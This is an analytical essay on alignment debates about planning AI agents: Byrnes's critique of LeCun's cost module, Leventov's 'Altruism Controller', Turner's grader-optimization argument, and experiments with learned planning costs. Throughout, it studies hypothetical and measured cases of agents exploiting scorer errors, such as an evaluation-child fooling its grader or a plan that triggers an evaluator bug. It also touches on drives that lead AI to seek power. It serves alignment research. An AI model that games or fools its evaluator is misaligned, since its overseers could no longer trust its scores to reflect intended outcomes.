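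Byrnes calls both problems adversarial because the agent's own search produces the difficult inputs. He connects the classifier's errors with *outer alignment*, whether the intrinsic cost tracks what the designers intended. He connects the critic's errors with *inner alignment*, whether a plan appeals to the agent as much as its future intrinsic cost warrants. He adds that solving the two separately may not be the best approach. If researchers could read the trained critic, they could compare it directly with the designers' intentions, and the intrinsic cost would not have to be perfect.

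Byrnes also argues that drives such as hunger and curiosity would lead an AI to seek power. That argument is about which drives to include, and his case about the classifier and the critic doesn't depend on it.

### How strong is the critique?

Byrnes argues from thought experiments, but later measurements support the mechanism. Bakshi and Bose's drawer-opening planner made perfect predictions and used a scorer that, much like the frozen classifier, was trained on people's judgments. When the planner searched hard, it stopped opening the drawer. TD-MPC2's critic greatly overestimated how much reward its policy network would get. But on other tasks, searching harder against a learned scorer improved the results. Byrnes concludes that an AI built this way would probably end up with strange and unpredictable motivations. The experiments make that plausible, but they involve narrow tasks and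 can't establish how likely it is for an agent with a very wide choice of actions.

One commenter objected that LeCun's intrinsic cost receives the world model's internal representation of a state, not raw video, and that this representation may separate a film of a happy person from an actual happy person much better than pixels do. Byrnes agreed that this might make the classifier's problem less severe, but saw two new difficulties. First, the raters would have to label representations that they can't read. If someone feels physically well but is distressed, the right label might depend on which aspect the AI is representing. Second, the representation would keep changing as the AI learned, while the cost function that takes it as input stayed fixed. For example, a fixed rule that uses a certain number as the distance to the nearest person would fail if that number later represented something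 else.

Engineers could also freeze the representation, but the agent would then learn less. Roman Leventov, another commenter, proposed a compromise in which the high-level parts of the world model change very slowly, perhaps hardly at all over five years, so that people and safeguards can keep up.

Byrnes considers one remedy, a penalty on plans that seem unlike the training data. He sees some promise in it but doesn't know how to make it work, because the obvious versions would also stop the AI from learning new things or doing research.

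### Leventov's modified design

In a separate post, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, Leventov (2023) proposes adding an "Altruism Controller" to H-JEPA, the hierarchical version of LeCun's world model. This module would record how much of each plan's score comes from social terms, such as people's happiness, and how much from instrumental ones, such as power and resources. The normal balance between them would depend on the setting and the level of planning. Saving energy may well dominate when a robot works out how to open a cupboard, but a plan for the whole day should depend mostly on whether people will be happy at the end of it. If instrumental terms dominated a plan to an unusual degree, or the situation was entirely new, the controller would make the agent reconsider at a higher level or reconfigure the module that proposes plans.

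This could help with an agent torn between serving people and serving itself, which is the worry Leventov takes up from Byrnes. It would help less with errors in the classifier or the critic. The textured film gets its excellent score from the social term, so a controller that checked only the balance of terms would approve it. It would also approve a strange plan that the critic wrongly expects to make everyone happy. The check for new situations might catch some of these cases, but standard novelty tests did little better than guessing in Tian, Wen and Li's experiments. Leventov says that the controller could fail or the robot could tamper with it, and that no practical rival approach is provably safe either.

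He also suggests adding many components to the critic, each trained to judge whether a plan meets the standards of one discipline, such as ethics, physics, psychology or game theory. He reasons that a term like "people are happy" depends on theories of what happiness is and how to recognize it, so an AI that doesn't share those theories will apply the term wrongly in new cases. He sees serious obstacles: people disagree about these disciplines, the work would need an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and he isn't sure that a network can learn an abstract discipline from examples.

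In a comment, Byrnes set aside disagreement among people by supposing that only one person's opinion counts, and that this person knows exactly what it means for a plan to show good philosophy or good physics. He wrote that he still would not know, even vaguely, what code to write. Leventov answered with another post, proposing to train the agent on the outputs of an "exemplary actor" built from a language model.

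Byrnes's objection is fair, since the proposal specifies what the new components should evaluate but not their training data or outputs. If engineers built them, each would be another trained network that the planner tries to satisfy. It would be harder for a bad plan to pass all of them at once, but they would still have to evaluate plans unlike any in their training data.

### LeCun's later answers

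LeCun does not seem to have replied to Byrnes's post, but his later talks touch on the same issues. In his slides for a talk at Harvard, he proposes solving the alignment problem by trial and error in sandboxes, closed test environments where a failure does no harm. He adds that people have long experience of designing objectives for humans and "superhuman entities" by making laws.

Testing in a sandbox could well reveal the textured film if the sandbox includes editing software and the test runs long enough. The comparison with law supports an immutable cost less well. Legislators amend laws when people find loopholes, and judges can consider what a law was meant to achieve. No judge interprets a frozen cost, and nobody can amend it until the engineers release a new version.

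The same Harvard slides list unsolved problems, including two close to those Byrnes raises: how to learn cost modules, for instance by giving a low cost to behaviour that people have demonstrated, and how to prevent bad plans in parts of the space where the world model is uncertain. LeCun evidently regards these as research problems to solve on the way to a safe design, while Byrnes thinks the design's safety depends on them.

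In the 2026 interview, LeCun says that future systems should predict how reliable their own predictions are. An agent could use such estimates to avoid Byrnes's strange plan, but LeCun recommends them there for finding actions whose outcomes are uncertain. The agent should take such an action, observe the result and correct its model, as infants do when they throw toys from a high chair. This is good advice when the experiments are harmless, but an agent would need some other way to tell which ones are safe.

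LeCun's remaining answer, as quoted in readers' comments under Zvi Mowshowitz's post *Transcript and brief response to twitter conversation* (2023), is that at worst people will fail to make such systems safe and so won't deploy them. One commenter replied that the real disagreement is over how much warning there will be, and how reliably a company like Meta would stop. Testing would easily reveal an AI that watches a film all day, but it gives no warning of a critic's error about a strange plan that no test has included.

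### A force limit and a happy family

The strength of each argument depends on what the cost measures. A sensor can read the force on a robot's joint directly, so a limit on that force needs no classifier, and engineers can freeze it without much risk that it will misjudge a new situation. A movement that causes excessive force also does so almost at once, so the simulated steps cover it and the critic hardly matters. If the world model predicts forces well and the guardrail outweighs everything else in the score, LeCun is right that the design itself prevents the harm.

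A measurable cost gives less protection when it builds up over a long time. In the humanoid running task, a program computes the reward from the simulator's state without a trained classifier, yet TD-MPC2's critic overestimated more on this task than on any other that Lin and colleagues measured. Byrnes's point about the critic therefore applies to simple costs too, although his point about the classifier does not.

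To follow LeCun's rule against running people over, a robot needs a trained network that recognizes people. People nearly always agree on whether a picture contains a person, so engineers can collect millions of labels, test the network on rare cases and measure how often it fails. A comment under Mowshowitz's post quotes Ivan Vendrov, who expects safety work on LeCun's design to resemble work on self-driving cars, where engineers can understand and debug each component by itself but need large, continuing investments in testing to learn how the components interact. That seems right for this kind of guardrail, but a planner may also come to prefer routes on which the network fails to detect a pedestrian.

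Empathy and subservience have no comparable test. Raters may disagree about whether someone is happy, so engineers can't be sure when the classifier is wrong. If a robot rearranges a family's house, whether they will be glad next month is also far beyond any planning horizon, so the critic has to forecast the future output of a classifier that may be wrong. LeCun lists these social drives as guardrails alongside the kitchen knife rule, but his argument for a fixed cost supports the knife rule much better. Byrnes thinks a solution probably exists, because something in the human brain makes most people capable of kindness, but nobody has yet worked out how to write it as a cost.

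## Does an agent that maximizes a grader's score want what the grader measures?

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, thinks designers shouldn't try to define kindness as a cost function. Kind people don't search for the plan that scores highest on an internal measure of kindness, and Turner would not build an AI that does. He made this case in two 2022 essays, the first written with Garrett Baker, and addressed some objections in a follow-up, *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading* (2022).

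Turner calls any procedure that scores plans a *grader*, and the part of the agent that proposes plans the *actor*. His standard example is an AI meant to make many diamonds. The designers build a grader that estimates how many diamonds a plan will lead to, and an actor whose only aim is to find plans with high estimates. Turner calls this design *grader optimization*.

### Two children

Suppose a mother wants her son to work hard and behave well at school, and she can choose what he cares about. *Value-child* cares about working hard and behaving well, while *evaluation-child* cares about doing what his mother would evaluate as working hard and behaving well.

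Each day evaluation-child thinks up some plans, rates them using his mental model of his mother, and picks the one with the highest rating. At first both children do their homework. Then evaluation-child's model becomes more accurate and includes his mother's crush on his gym teacher. Plans that keep him near the gym teacher now get slightly better ratings, so he works a little less and spends a little more time around the gym. When he is much smarter, he works out how his mother judges plans. He finds that if he scribbles certain symbols on a blackboard and tilts his head at 63 degrees, the model returns 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9, and nothing he cares about gives him a reason not to do it.

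Value-child also judges plans, but he drops a plan when he predicts that it would stop him working hard. In Turner's example, his friends are talking about a video game one morning at school, and he predicts that he will still be thinking about it in mathematics class, so he finds an excuse to walk away. He never asks how highly he will rate his morning. As he grows up, he also avoids things that might weaken his values, because a later self who cared less would work less.

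### The argument step by step

Turner doesn't number his premises, but the argument goes roughly as follows.

1. The search of a grader optimizer has one aim, which is to find a plan with the highest possible grade.
2. A plan can get a high grade by producing diamonds or by making the grader overestimate them. The agent has no preference between the two.
3. If an agent can do many different things over a long time, some plans will fool any grader that people can build, and get better grades than the honest plans.
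4. A capable agent that searches widely will find such plans.
5. Therefore a capable grader optimizer will carry out a plan that fools its grader.
6. An agent can value diamonds directly instead, and then it has no reason to look for plans that fool its own judgment.
7. Therefore designers should give up on grader optimization and train agents to value diamonds.

Steps 5 and 7 are conclusions and the others are premises. On step 3, Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of equal intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter than the actor. He thinks the common claim that checking a plan is easier than inventing one stops being true when the inventor knows how the checker works and wants only a high mark.

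He also finds it suspicious that the problem seems to arise whatever the goal is. Human values are complicated, but he sees no robust grader even for planting flowers, petting dogs or moving a single strawberry, once a superintelligent actor is searching for ways to score well on it. He concludes that the design causes the problem.

### Taking the maximum over all plans

Theorists often idealize an agent as one that considers every possible plan and carries out the one with the highest utility. AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent with unlimited computing power, works this way. Considering more plans can lead the agent to a worse choice, because it may pick a bad plan that its utility function overrates. With ten possible actions at each step, there are 10²⁰ plans of 20 steps. Turner says that taking the maximum over all possible plans causes the optimizer's curse at full strength.

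He gives examples of scoring rules and the plans that would defeat them. In one, a panel of enhanced humans thinks for 5,000 years about how many diamonds a plan will produce. Some plan would impair the minds of the people studying it, so that they stop early and write down a huge number. In another, a program predicts the world a century ahead and counts the diamonds. The winning plan may make diamonds that last just long enough to be counted, or exploit a mistake in the prediction. If the agent scores plans with its own learned concept of a diamond, the winning plan may produce an object that triggers the concept more strongly than any diamond does, like the textured film in Byrnes's example.

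Wei Dai, a commenter, said a sensible judge would spend the first 4,999 years improving their mind and tools, then return an error for any plan they still couldn't judge safely. Turner answered that the procedure would still be hacked unless it handled every possible input correctly.

Turner also objects that such designs break what he calls the non-adversarial principle, which says that designers should not run a computation that is trying to hurt them, even if they expect to contain it. An analogy for this is a toaster with a small refrigerator inside that cools the toast while the element heats it. Similarly, one part of a grader optimizer looks for ways to deceive the grader while another tries not to be deceived, and both use resources.

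Charles Foster, another commenter, pointed out that an agent that maximizes over all plans considers what would happen if it carried out each plan, but not what would happen if it *chose plans by this method*. An agent that considered both would predict that the method tends to select a plan that fools the grader, and it would use another method. Turner's alternative depends on agents that can make this prediction and change their method in response.

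### What Turner is not objecting to

Turner does not object to rewarding an agent during training. If trainers give a reward each time the agent touches a diamond, the reward changes the agent's habits, but the agent need not be trying to get rewards. When a reader asked why he wrote "grader" instead of the more usual "critic", Turner said he didn't want people to think he opposed using a learned evaluation to train an actor. So a critic used only for training falls outside his argument, but TD-MPC2 also uses its critic to choose plans, which makes that critic a grader.

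The argument also isn't about tampering, where an agent breaks into its grader to change the output. The grader doesn't have to exist physically. It could be defined as the rating Albert Einstein would give a plan if he thought about it for a while.

Comparing a few plans does not make a person a grader optimizer. Turner imagines choosing among five ways to spend the day with his brother and taking the one that sounds most fun. He would be a grader optimizer only if his sole goal in life were to find the plan that he would rate as the most fun. A quiz at the end of the second essay describes two versions of a man called Bill. One cares about diamonds, and when someone breaks into his workshop, he tries to work out where his diamonds went. The other, a grader optimizer, wants only to *believe* that he has diamonds, and studies neuroscience to find out how to delude himself.

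Turner also expects little trouble when an agent chooses from a small set of actions, but he begins to worry when an action can be as open-ended as three paragraphs of English.

### Is a planner with a critic a grader optimizer?

Turner clarified on 26 December 2022 that grader optimization means a design in which the grader's output is the main or only quantity that the actor optimizes. LeCun's planner seems to fit this definition by construction, because it ranks plans only by their score.

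However, Turner denies that a very similar program is a grader optimizer. He sketches the program in rough code in an appendix to the follow-up, to show how an agent that values diamonds might plan. He calls the agent's value a "diamond shard". A shard is a learned influence on decisions.

1. The agent starts with a plan to do nothing. The world model predicts the consequences, and the diamond shard scores them.
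2. A generative model suggests five changes to the plan.
3. The agent predicts the consequences of each change, and adopts a change if the shard gives it a higher score.
4. It repeats this to improve the plan and carries out the result, which may itself be a plan to search in some other way.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, was surprised to see this offered as the alternative. The loop looked to him like an ordinary optimizer, with the world model and shard together as its grader. Turner replied that a grader optimizer would seek high outputs from the diamond evaluator instead of diamonds. Shah agreed that such an agent could behave differently, and gave the example of a plan to search the evaluator for a bug that makes its output jump to infinity. Turner's program would reject this plan because it leads to no diamonds.

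Some invented numbers show how much this difference achieves.

| Plan | Diamonds the world model predicts | Evaluator's output that it predicts | Diamonds in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve the synthesis process | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Trigger the bug | 0 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Use a process that the world model misjudges | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |

An agent that ranks plans by the evaluator's future output triggers the bug, while one that ranks them by predicted diamonds does not. But if the second agent's search reaches the misjudged process, it will choose that process and also make no diamonds.

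LeCun's planner resembles the agent that ranks plans by predicted diamonds, because it applies its costs to predicted states and doesn't try to predict what its cost module will output later. That removes one reason to tamper with that module, but Turner says that tampering isn't the failure he means, and that evaluation-child also uses his grader to judge possible futures directly. The planner is a grader optimizer according to that passage, but it may not be one according to Turner's answer to Shah.

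When pressed to define a grader optimizer, Turner offered Shah several definitions. One covers agents whose decisions aim to make some module's evaluations as high as possible, and LeCun's planner fits it. Another covers agents that plan around what the grader would output, instead of just using it to rate plans higher or lower, and LeCun's planner fits that one less well. Turner said he didn't think any of the definitions was sufficient. Shah had no coherent idea of a grader optimizer that included the designs Turner criticized but excluded Turner's own program.

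Byrnes argued that people, almost by definition, do what they feel motivated to do, and in that sense everyone's brain picks plans that its own grader rates highly. He distinguished this from hedonism, which involves thinking about one's own grader and doing whatever will give it a high reading. Turner did not disagree. LeCun's planner is not a hedonist in this sense, but neither was Bakshi and Bose's drawer-opening planner, which had no model of its own scorer. That planner still failed when it searched hard, so a planner can exploit errors in its score without representing the score as a goal.

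Turner's program and CEM differ mostly in how hard they search. Turner's program takes suggestions five at a time from a generator trained on diamond-making, while CEM may rank thousands of action sequences. Both choose by the score alone, so it seems more useful to call both grader optimizers and ask how much their searches can find.

### Could the policy network hold the values?

In Turner's alternative, values form inside the agent as training strengthens some of its habits and weakens others. *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) describes how this might work with diamonds. The trainers reward the agent for approaching a diamond. They then replace the diamond with other objects and penalize the agent for approaching those, so that it doesn't learn to value gems or shiny things in general. They do this early, before the agent knows enough about its training to game it.

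One advantage of training an agent with rewards is that the trainers' rewards only need to be right about what the agent actually does, whereas a planner's grader also has to be right about plans that are never carried out. A planner that considers 9,000 plans per decision grades nine million plans over 1,000 decisions and carries out at most 1,000 of them.

A planner with a critic might have such values in its policy network, which proposes plans. Turner told Shah that an agent's plan generator and its grader can't be swapped independently. An animal-welfare activist and a businessman grade plans differently, and they also think of different plans, because each has learned from different experience. If a policy network proposed a few sensible plans and the critic only chose among those, the network might never propose a plan that fools the critic.

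In the current planners TD-MPC2 and RP1, the networks that propose plans are themselves trained to maximize the critic's score. Turner accepts that kind of training in principle, but here it also passes the critic's errors on to the network. BMPC's network learns to imitate its planner, so it also learns whatever behaviour the planner's score favoured.

Even a good generator gives limited protection if the score has enough influence. One commenter worked this out for an agent that picks a distribution π over plans by maximizing its expected score minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far π departs from the generator's own distribution p. The solution is

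π(plan) ∝ p(plan) × e^(U(plan))

where U is the score. MPPI's weights have the same form. Suppose the generator proposes ordinary plans almost always, and a strange plan once in a million times. If the critic scores the strange plan 10 points higher than the ordinary ones, the agent picks it about 2% of the time. At 15 points higher, it picks it 77% of the time. The generator's reluctance is worth about 14 points, the natural logarithm of a million, and an error bigger than that overwhelms it.

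Foster more or less accepted the mathematics but pointed out that drawing a sample from such a distribution is different from searching for the single best plan. Another commenter gave the example of using GPT-3 to write a 600-token essay praising a company. Sampling the essay from the model should give something readable, while searching for the best-scoring 600 tokens might well return the word "good" over and over.

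### Giving up planning

Several readers thought Turner was asking for too much. One said that unless planning doesn't work, or everyone agrees not to build systems that search for high-scoring plans, researchers will have to learn how to make such systems safe. Planning does work. TD-MPC2 scored far higher with its planner than without it, and few designers would give up that gain because of an argument about superintelligence.

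Turner replied that he objects to certain designs, not to planning. The same reader also doubted that open-ended tasks make a grader inside the agent easier to fool. Turner thinks they do, because more can happen in them. For example, it's much harder to manipulate a human judge's emotions with a position in the computer game *Dota 2* than with a real situation that plays on the judge's particular insecurities.

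Wei Dai argued that a company whose AI comes as close as it can to maximizing over all plans will beat a company whose AI doesn't. Turner thought this was backwards, because the maximizer has to spend effort defending its utility function against bad plans that its own search finds. He thought a wiser agent would avoid large parts of the search. He himself usually considers at most three plans.

Wei Dai considered this still maximizing, just over fewer plans. He argued that people already plan the way Turner recommends, and they still get scammed, join cults and invent crazy ideologies. An AI as competent as a whole society might need to search as much as a society does, and so come across dangerous ideas as often. Turner granted part of this and raised his estimate of how common such ideas are, though he noted that many come from people trying to win converts. I think Wei Dai has the stronger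 argument. Three plans are enough for a day out with one's brother, but a machine that is supposed to find unfamiliar ways of making diamonds must search more widely, and it will come across more misjudged plans as it does.

### Is value-child any safer?

Byrnes's main objection is that value-child has the same problem, only where it is harder to see. Suppose a programmer who wants diamonds builds an AI that values diamonds as the AI understands them. If its concept of a diamond differs from the programmer's, the AI may find a way to make huge quantities of something that only it would call a diamond. The AI would think this was a great idea, even though the programmer would consider it an exploit. With a grader, the mismatch is between the programmer's concept and the grader's, but the result is much the same.

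Byrnes also thinks Turner's argument applies only to simple graders that nobody updates, that judge plans only by their consequences, and that face an enormous range of plans. A grader could also mark a plan down for seeming sketchy, for instance. After they discussed it, Turner attributed their apparent disagreement to his own unclear writing, which led to the December clarification.

In the follow-up, Turner answers a similar objection by pointing out that if his child likes mocha and he likes latte, the child isn't searching for drinks that exploit the difference. This is reassuring for many mismatches. But he concedes that an AI that values paperclips will systematically choose plans that are bad for people who value love. He fairly classes this as a different problem from the optimizer's curse, but the distinction doesn't reduce the harm to those people.

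Shah asked how anyone would get value-child. Training might instead produce an "almost-value-child" who values challenges that require hard work, and so signs up for harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse marks. Similarly, trainers might mistake a picture of diamonds held in front of the camera for real diamonds, reward the AI, and so teach it to value pictures. Or they might reinforce the AI's thought that a plan will make pretty, transparent rocks, which could lead it to fill the universe with quartz instead of diamonds.

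Foster answered that grader optimization requires both an actor that really pursues the grades and a grader that none of the actor's plans can fool. Direct values require only an actor that really pursues diamonds, which can make mistakes but will use its own intelligence to avoid them. Shah agreed about these requirements but not that they favor direct values. He thought both designs face the same underlying difficulty of accurately evaluating what an AI is planning, and that whoever solved it could build either one safely. A good grader would assess the reasoning behind a plan as well as the plan itself, and would reject any proposal to look for errors in the grader.

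Their views ended up close. Foster agreed that direct values aren't obviously better, but still found them more promising. Shah would rather have a grader when people don't yet know what they want, because a grader can favour plans that help them find out. Turner guessed that he and Shah mainly disagreed about training. He thought training the right values into an agent would be moderately hard or hard, and training a grader optimizer would be "very very hard", while Shah would call both hard.

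Value-child can also be fooled. A commenter called tailcalled imagined value-child reading some popular neuroscience, concluding that surgery would make him more hardworking, and asking a friend to operate on his brain. Turner agreed that this could happen, but argued that value-child stumbles into such errors while evaluation-child looks for them. But CEM also finds errors without looking for them, because it searches for high scores and some plans score highly by mistake. If value-child ranked thousands of plans by how hard he expected to work, he would find brain surgery and even worse plans in the same way.

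So his safety depends on not searching like that, and on knowing why not to. Vivek Hebbar, another commenter, suggested that an agent might know this by using its own evaluator to score the plan "search very widely and do whatever you rate highest". The evaluator predicts that this would turn up something it misjudges and gives the plan a low score, so the agent doesn't do it. CEM and MPPI can't do this, because designers fix the number of rounds and the plans consist of motor commands. A planner that kept records could learn some of this, such as stopping its search early on the Wall task, even though it couldn't tell which plans were bad.

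Another commenter thought that value-child would become less safe as he matured. A child who has learned to avoid spiders by habit may agree to sleep in a haunted house for a bet because he doesn't think about whether it has spiders. A more mature agent notices the habit, concludes that it wants to avoid spiders, and checks every plan for them. This makes it far more capable in new situations, but it also gives it an explicit goal that it can maximize. Foster replied that the old habits would still determine what the agent did with the new goal, and that few children who value kindness grow up to abandon it for a theory. Human adults are reasonable evidence for that, but they can't rewrite themselves as an AI might.

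### How good does the grader have to be?

A correspondent sent Turner a counterexample. In it, the grader gives 1 to a plan to sit on a chair and chew bubble gum in one exactly specified way, and 0 to every other plan. An agent that maximizes this grade will sit down and chew gum, and no plan can fool the grader. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, had made a similar point some months earlier. Turner agreed, and limited his claim to plans that the designers couldn't have specified themselves. This limit barely weakens his claim, since designers use a planner to get plans they haven't thought of.

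But the gum-chewer does exactly what its designers want, even though its search selects plans only for a high grade and would choose one that fooled the grader if it could. Turner accepts that an agent with a perfect grader would also work in theory. Caring about grades instead of diamonds is therefore not enough to cause a disaster. Turner's argument also needs its third premise, that some plan fools the grader and outscores the plans that do the intended task, and its fourth, that the search will find that plan.

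Those premises hold for some planners and not for others. Turner's 95% concerns a grader that is secure against an actor as intelligent as itself. Most planners don't need one that secure, because the grader only has to rank the plans that the search reaches. The distance score on the Wall task ranked those plans well enough once the position labels were right, although nobody had made it secure against every plan. The drawer-opening scorer did not rank them well enough. None of these experiments comes close to the case Turner cares about most, a superintelligent actor with the whole world to act in. His third premise seems quite likely to be true in that case.

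His advice to train values instead also needs the sixth premise, which has much less support. People can value diamonds or hard work without trying to fool themselves, so such minds are possible, but this doesn't show that trainers can produce one on purpose, or that it would stay safe while searching as widely as a useful planner must. Even if every grader has flaws, designers gain by switching only if they can instil the right values more reliably than they can build a grader good enough for the search they intend to run. Turner, Shah and Foster argue about this using only thought experiments.

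## How can one tell which objective a planner is pursuing?

Turner and Shah argued about agents that nobody has built, but engineers with a working planner can read its code, log every score and, in a simulator, carry out every plan that the search considered. They still have to decide what counts as the planner's objective, which LeCun describes in two ways in his 2022 paper. In one paragraph, he writes that the agent's "overall objective" is to stay in states with low average energy, where energy is the intrinsic cost plus the critic's output. In the next, he writes that its "ultimate goal" is to minimize the intrinsic cost over the long run, and Meta AI's summary repeats that version.

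The written objective and the energy lead to the same plans if the critic predicts future costs correctly and the energy combines those predictions with the written cost correctly. Otherwise the planner chooses plans according to the energy, because that is the number it computes.

### From the written cost to the planner's score

The household robot's engineers wrote a rule that subtracts one point at each step for every item on the table. The score used to rank the robot's plans can differ from this rule for five reasons.

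1. The cost function never sees the table itself. It reads a learned representation of the table, so the encoder affects what counts as an item.
2. The configurator decides how much each part of the cost matters for the current task.
3. Beyond the last simulated step, the critic's estimate stands in for the written cost.
4. That estimate may be wrong, especially for plans unlike the training data, as Byrnes warned.
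5. The search compares many plans and tends to pick one that the errors flatter.

Some of the critic's departure from the intrinsic cost is deliberate. In LeCun's design, the critic not only forecasts that cost but also lets the configurator use a learned cost to direct the agent toward a subgoal, such as opening the dishwasher. He also suggests that an agent could watch an expert, infer what the expert seems to be optimizing, and add that objective to its critic. Terms like these don't forecast the intrinsic cost, so measuring it later can't show that they are wrong.

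### A perfect critic can change the objective

LeCun's score adds the intrinsic cost and the critic's output at every simulated step. Suppose the critic predicts the intrinsic cost one step ahead and is always right. Call the intrinsic costs of the next three steps c₁, c₂ and c₃. A planner that simulates two steps then computes

F = (c₁ + c₂) + (c₂ + c₃) = c₁ + 2c₂ + c₃

The cost of the second step counts twice.

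| Plan | Costs at steps 1, 2 and 3 | Actual total | Planner's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay now | 5, 0, 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Pay later | 0, 3, 0 | 3 | 6 |

The planner pays 5 now to avoid paying 3 a step later. The world model, the critic and the search all worked perfectly.

LeCun also allows for a critic that predicts the sum of all future costs. If that critic is perfect and there is no discount, a cost at step 2 counts twice, a cost at step 3 counts three times, and so on up to the horizon. A planner that simulates ten steps would accept a cost of 9 at the first step to avoid a cost of 1 at the tenth. A plan with a lower cost than another at every step still gets the better score, so the distortion matters only when a plan trades an early cost against a late one, which is largely what planners are for.

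The problem is easy to fix by adding the critic's value only once, after the last simulated step, as TD-MPC2 does. The two plans then get their correct totals of 5 and 3. Anyone who built the agent would probably notice the problem, but testing the critic would not reveal it, because the critic makes no errors.

### One written rule, several rankings

A planner can score a plan by its predicted distance from a goal picture. This rule fits on one line and involves no critic, but what the distance measures depends on the encoder. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, examined the rule in DotWall, where a ball must pass through a doorway to move between two rooms. To exclude prediction errors, they drew the ball at every permitted position, encoded each image and measured its distance to the encoded goal.

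Close to the goal, a smaller distance usually meant a shorter route. Farther away, the rule could favour a spot on the wrong side of the wall, because a ball there looks much like a ball at the goal. A second pretrained encoder also put positions in the wrong order, and which encoder did worse depended on the goal. The same line of code therefore ranks states differently depending on which encoder supplies its input.

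Mylonas and Spyropoulos then changed only the scoring. They added a small network, an adapter, that transforms the representations just before the planner measures the distance. They trained it on the agent's own routes so that an image from late in a successful trip would get a lower cost than an earlier one from the same trip. The first trips started near the goal, and later trips started progressively farther away. The method never used the true length of a route.

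Replacing the plain distance with the adapter's ranking, while keeping the encoder, world model, search settings, starts and goals unchanged, raised success in DotWall from 54% to 98% of 50 trials, and from 82% to 96% in a U-shaped maze. When the wall blocked the straight line to the goal, success rose from 4 of 23 trials to 22 of 23. Since nothing else changed, the old ranking must have caused most of those failures. The adapter had also learned something more general than one floor plan. In 16 cases where the researchers had moved the wall and the door, it ordered 85.8% of pairs of positions correctly, compared with 71.9% for the plain distance.

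In *Temporal-Distance-JEPA*, Bai and Xiong (2026) compared LeWorldModel's distance with a cost learned from recordings. If one image came 12 steps before another in the same recording, they trained the cost of getting from the first to the second towards 12, and they pushed costs up for pairs from different recordings. On held-out recordings of Push-T, the task with the T-shaped block, the number of steps between two images had a rank correlation of 0.65 with LeWorldModel's distance and 0.95 with the learned cost.

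But with the same trained model, the planner succeeded in 69% of Push-T trials when it minimized the learned cost and in 86% when it minimized plain distance. Almost all the failures with the learned cost came after the pusher had touched the block, when success depends on small differences in position and angle. A cost can track progress well across whole recordings and still misrank the few similar plans the planner must choose from.

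Bai and Xiong's training also changed the representation. On a task with a robot arm and a cube, a planner using the same written rule, plain distance, succeeded in 68.0% of trials with the original LeWorldModel and 82.2% with their version. Some of that gain may come from better predictions, because they also trained the model to predict several steps ahead.

### Four answers for one robot

Engineers could ask four different questions about the robot that stacks plates at the edge of the table. The answers don't agree.

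| Question | Answer for the plate-stacking robot |
|---|---|
| What did the designers write? | A cost for every item left on the table |
| What ranks its plans? | A score that favours tall stacks |
| What does it do when events show that the critic was wrong? | It stops stacking, provided the critic is still learning |
| What stays the same if the engineers retrain the critic from another random seed? | It prefers a clear table, and probably still likes stacks |

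The designers' text is the easiest of these to check, and it states what the training is supposed to aim at. But a phrase like "reach the goal" leaves out details that can change the results. On Reacher, a two-jointed arm, Bai and Xiong usually scored a plan by a mixture of the cost at its end and the average cost along the way. In single runs with this score, their learned cost succeeded in 96% of trials and LeWorldModel in 94%. When they counted only the cost at the end, their learned cost succeeded in 74% and LeWorldModel in 86%. *Time-to-Goal* (2026), which also replaces plain distance with a learned cost, describes a third version that adds up the distances for the last few predicted states.

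### Measuring what ranks the plans

A planner's success rate is a poor measure of how well it ranks candidate plans. Zhang and Li found that JEPA-WM solved about 90% of episodes in a maze when it could replan, whether each search was small or large. When they examined single plans from the small search, at least one of the final candidates would have reached the goal in 90.3% of episodes, but the candidate with the best score reached it in only 56.2%. Most of these bad choices did not show up in the success rate because the planner could replan.

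They also tested whether the score depended on the goal at all. They scored the image that each candidate actually led to against the goal image from a different episode. If the ranking depends on the right goal, the wrong image should make it useless. This happened on three tasks, where the regret, which is 1 for a random pick, rose to between 1.01 and 1.33 for the planner's final candidates. On a fourth task, where a robot arm reaches past a wall, the regret was 0.83 with the right image and 0.91 with the wrong one, so the score seems to have depended little on the particular goal.

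For other sets of candidates, such as recorded or hand-made action sequences, the wrong picture still did better than chance on the first three tasks, so part of what the score rewarded there was common to many goals. Comparing the score only with a random pick would not have revealed this.

Ranking a fixed set of plans more accurately doesn't guarantee better behaviour. Zhang and Li trained two new scorers that ranked fixed candidates more accurately than the original distance, but neither raised the success rate. Their method also needs a simulator that can return to exactly the same state for every candidate. A household robot clearing a table couldn't put the dishes back exactly as they were before trying each of 64 plans.

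### When events show that the critic was wrong

Once the critic has learned that nobody collects the stacks, the robot stops building them. This is good evidence that the robot was trying to reduce the written cost and built the stacks because it wrongly predicted that they would do so.

However, the training corrects the critic, and the planner has no part in this. The planner doesn't check whether the critic is right, or favour plans that would test it. Suppose the manufacturer stops training the critic before selling the robot, to keep its behaviour predictable. The robot then goes on stacking plates, however often they stay where they are. Its planner runs the same code as before, but the answer to the question has changed because it depended on the training, which has stopped.

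A correction may also come too late to undo the error's effects. A planning network like RP1's, trained to score well under one world model and critic, may still behave as it did before after engineers fix them.

### Retraining the critic from another random seed

Because a neural network starts training from random weights, two critics trained on the same data can give similar estimates for familiar states but different ones for unfamiliar states, where the data hardly constrain them. An engineer could therefore retrain the critic from a new seed and see which of the planner's preferences stay the same.

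These numbers are illustrative. The robot has three ways to clear the table. Its recordings contain very few trays or trolleys, so each critic's predictions of how well those would work are guesses. Lower scores are better.

| Plan | Actual total cost | Score with critic A | Score with critic B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry items off one by one | 66 | 70 | 68 |
| Load a trolley | 93 | 95 | 50 |
| Load a tray | 102 | 46 | 105 |

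With critic A, the robot loads the tray, and an observer might conclude that it prefers trays. With critic B, it loads the trolley and ranks the tray last. The two critics give similar scores to carrying the items, and those scores are also their most accurate. If the planner used the average of the two critics' scores, carrying would win with the lowest score, 69, against 72.5 for the trolley and 75.5 for the tray. The preference for trays comes from one training run, so it would be odd to call it the robot's objective.

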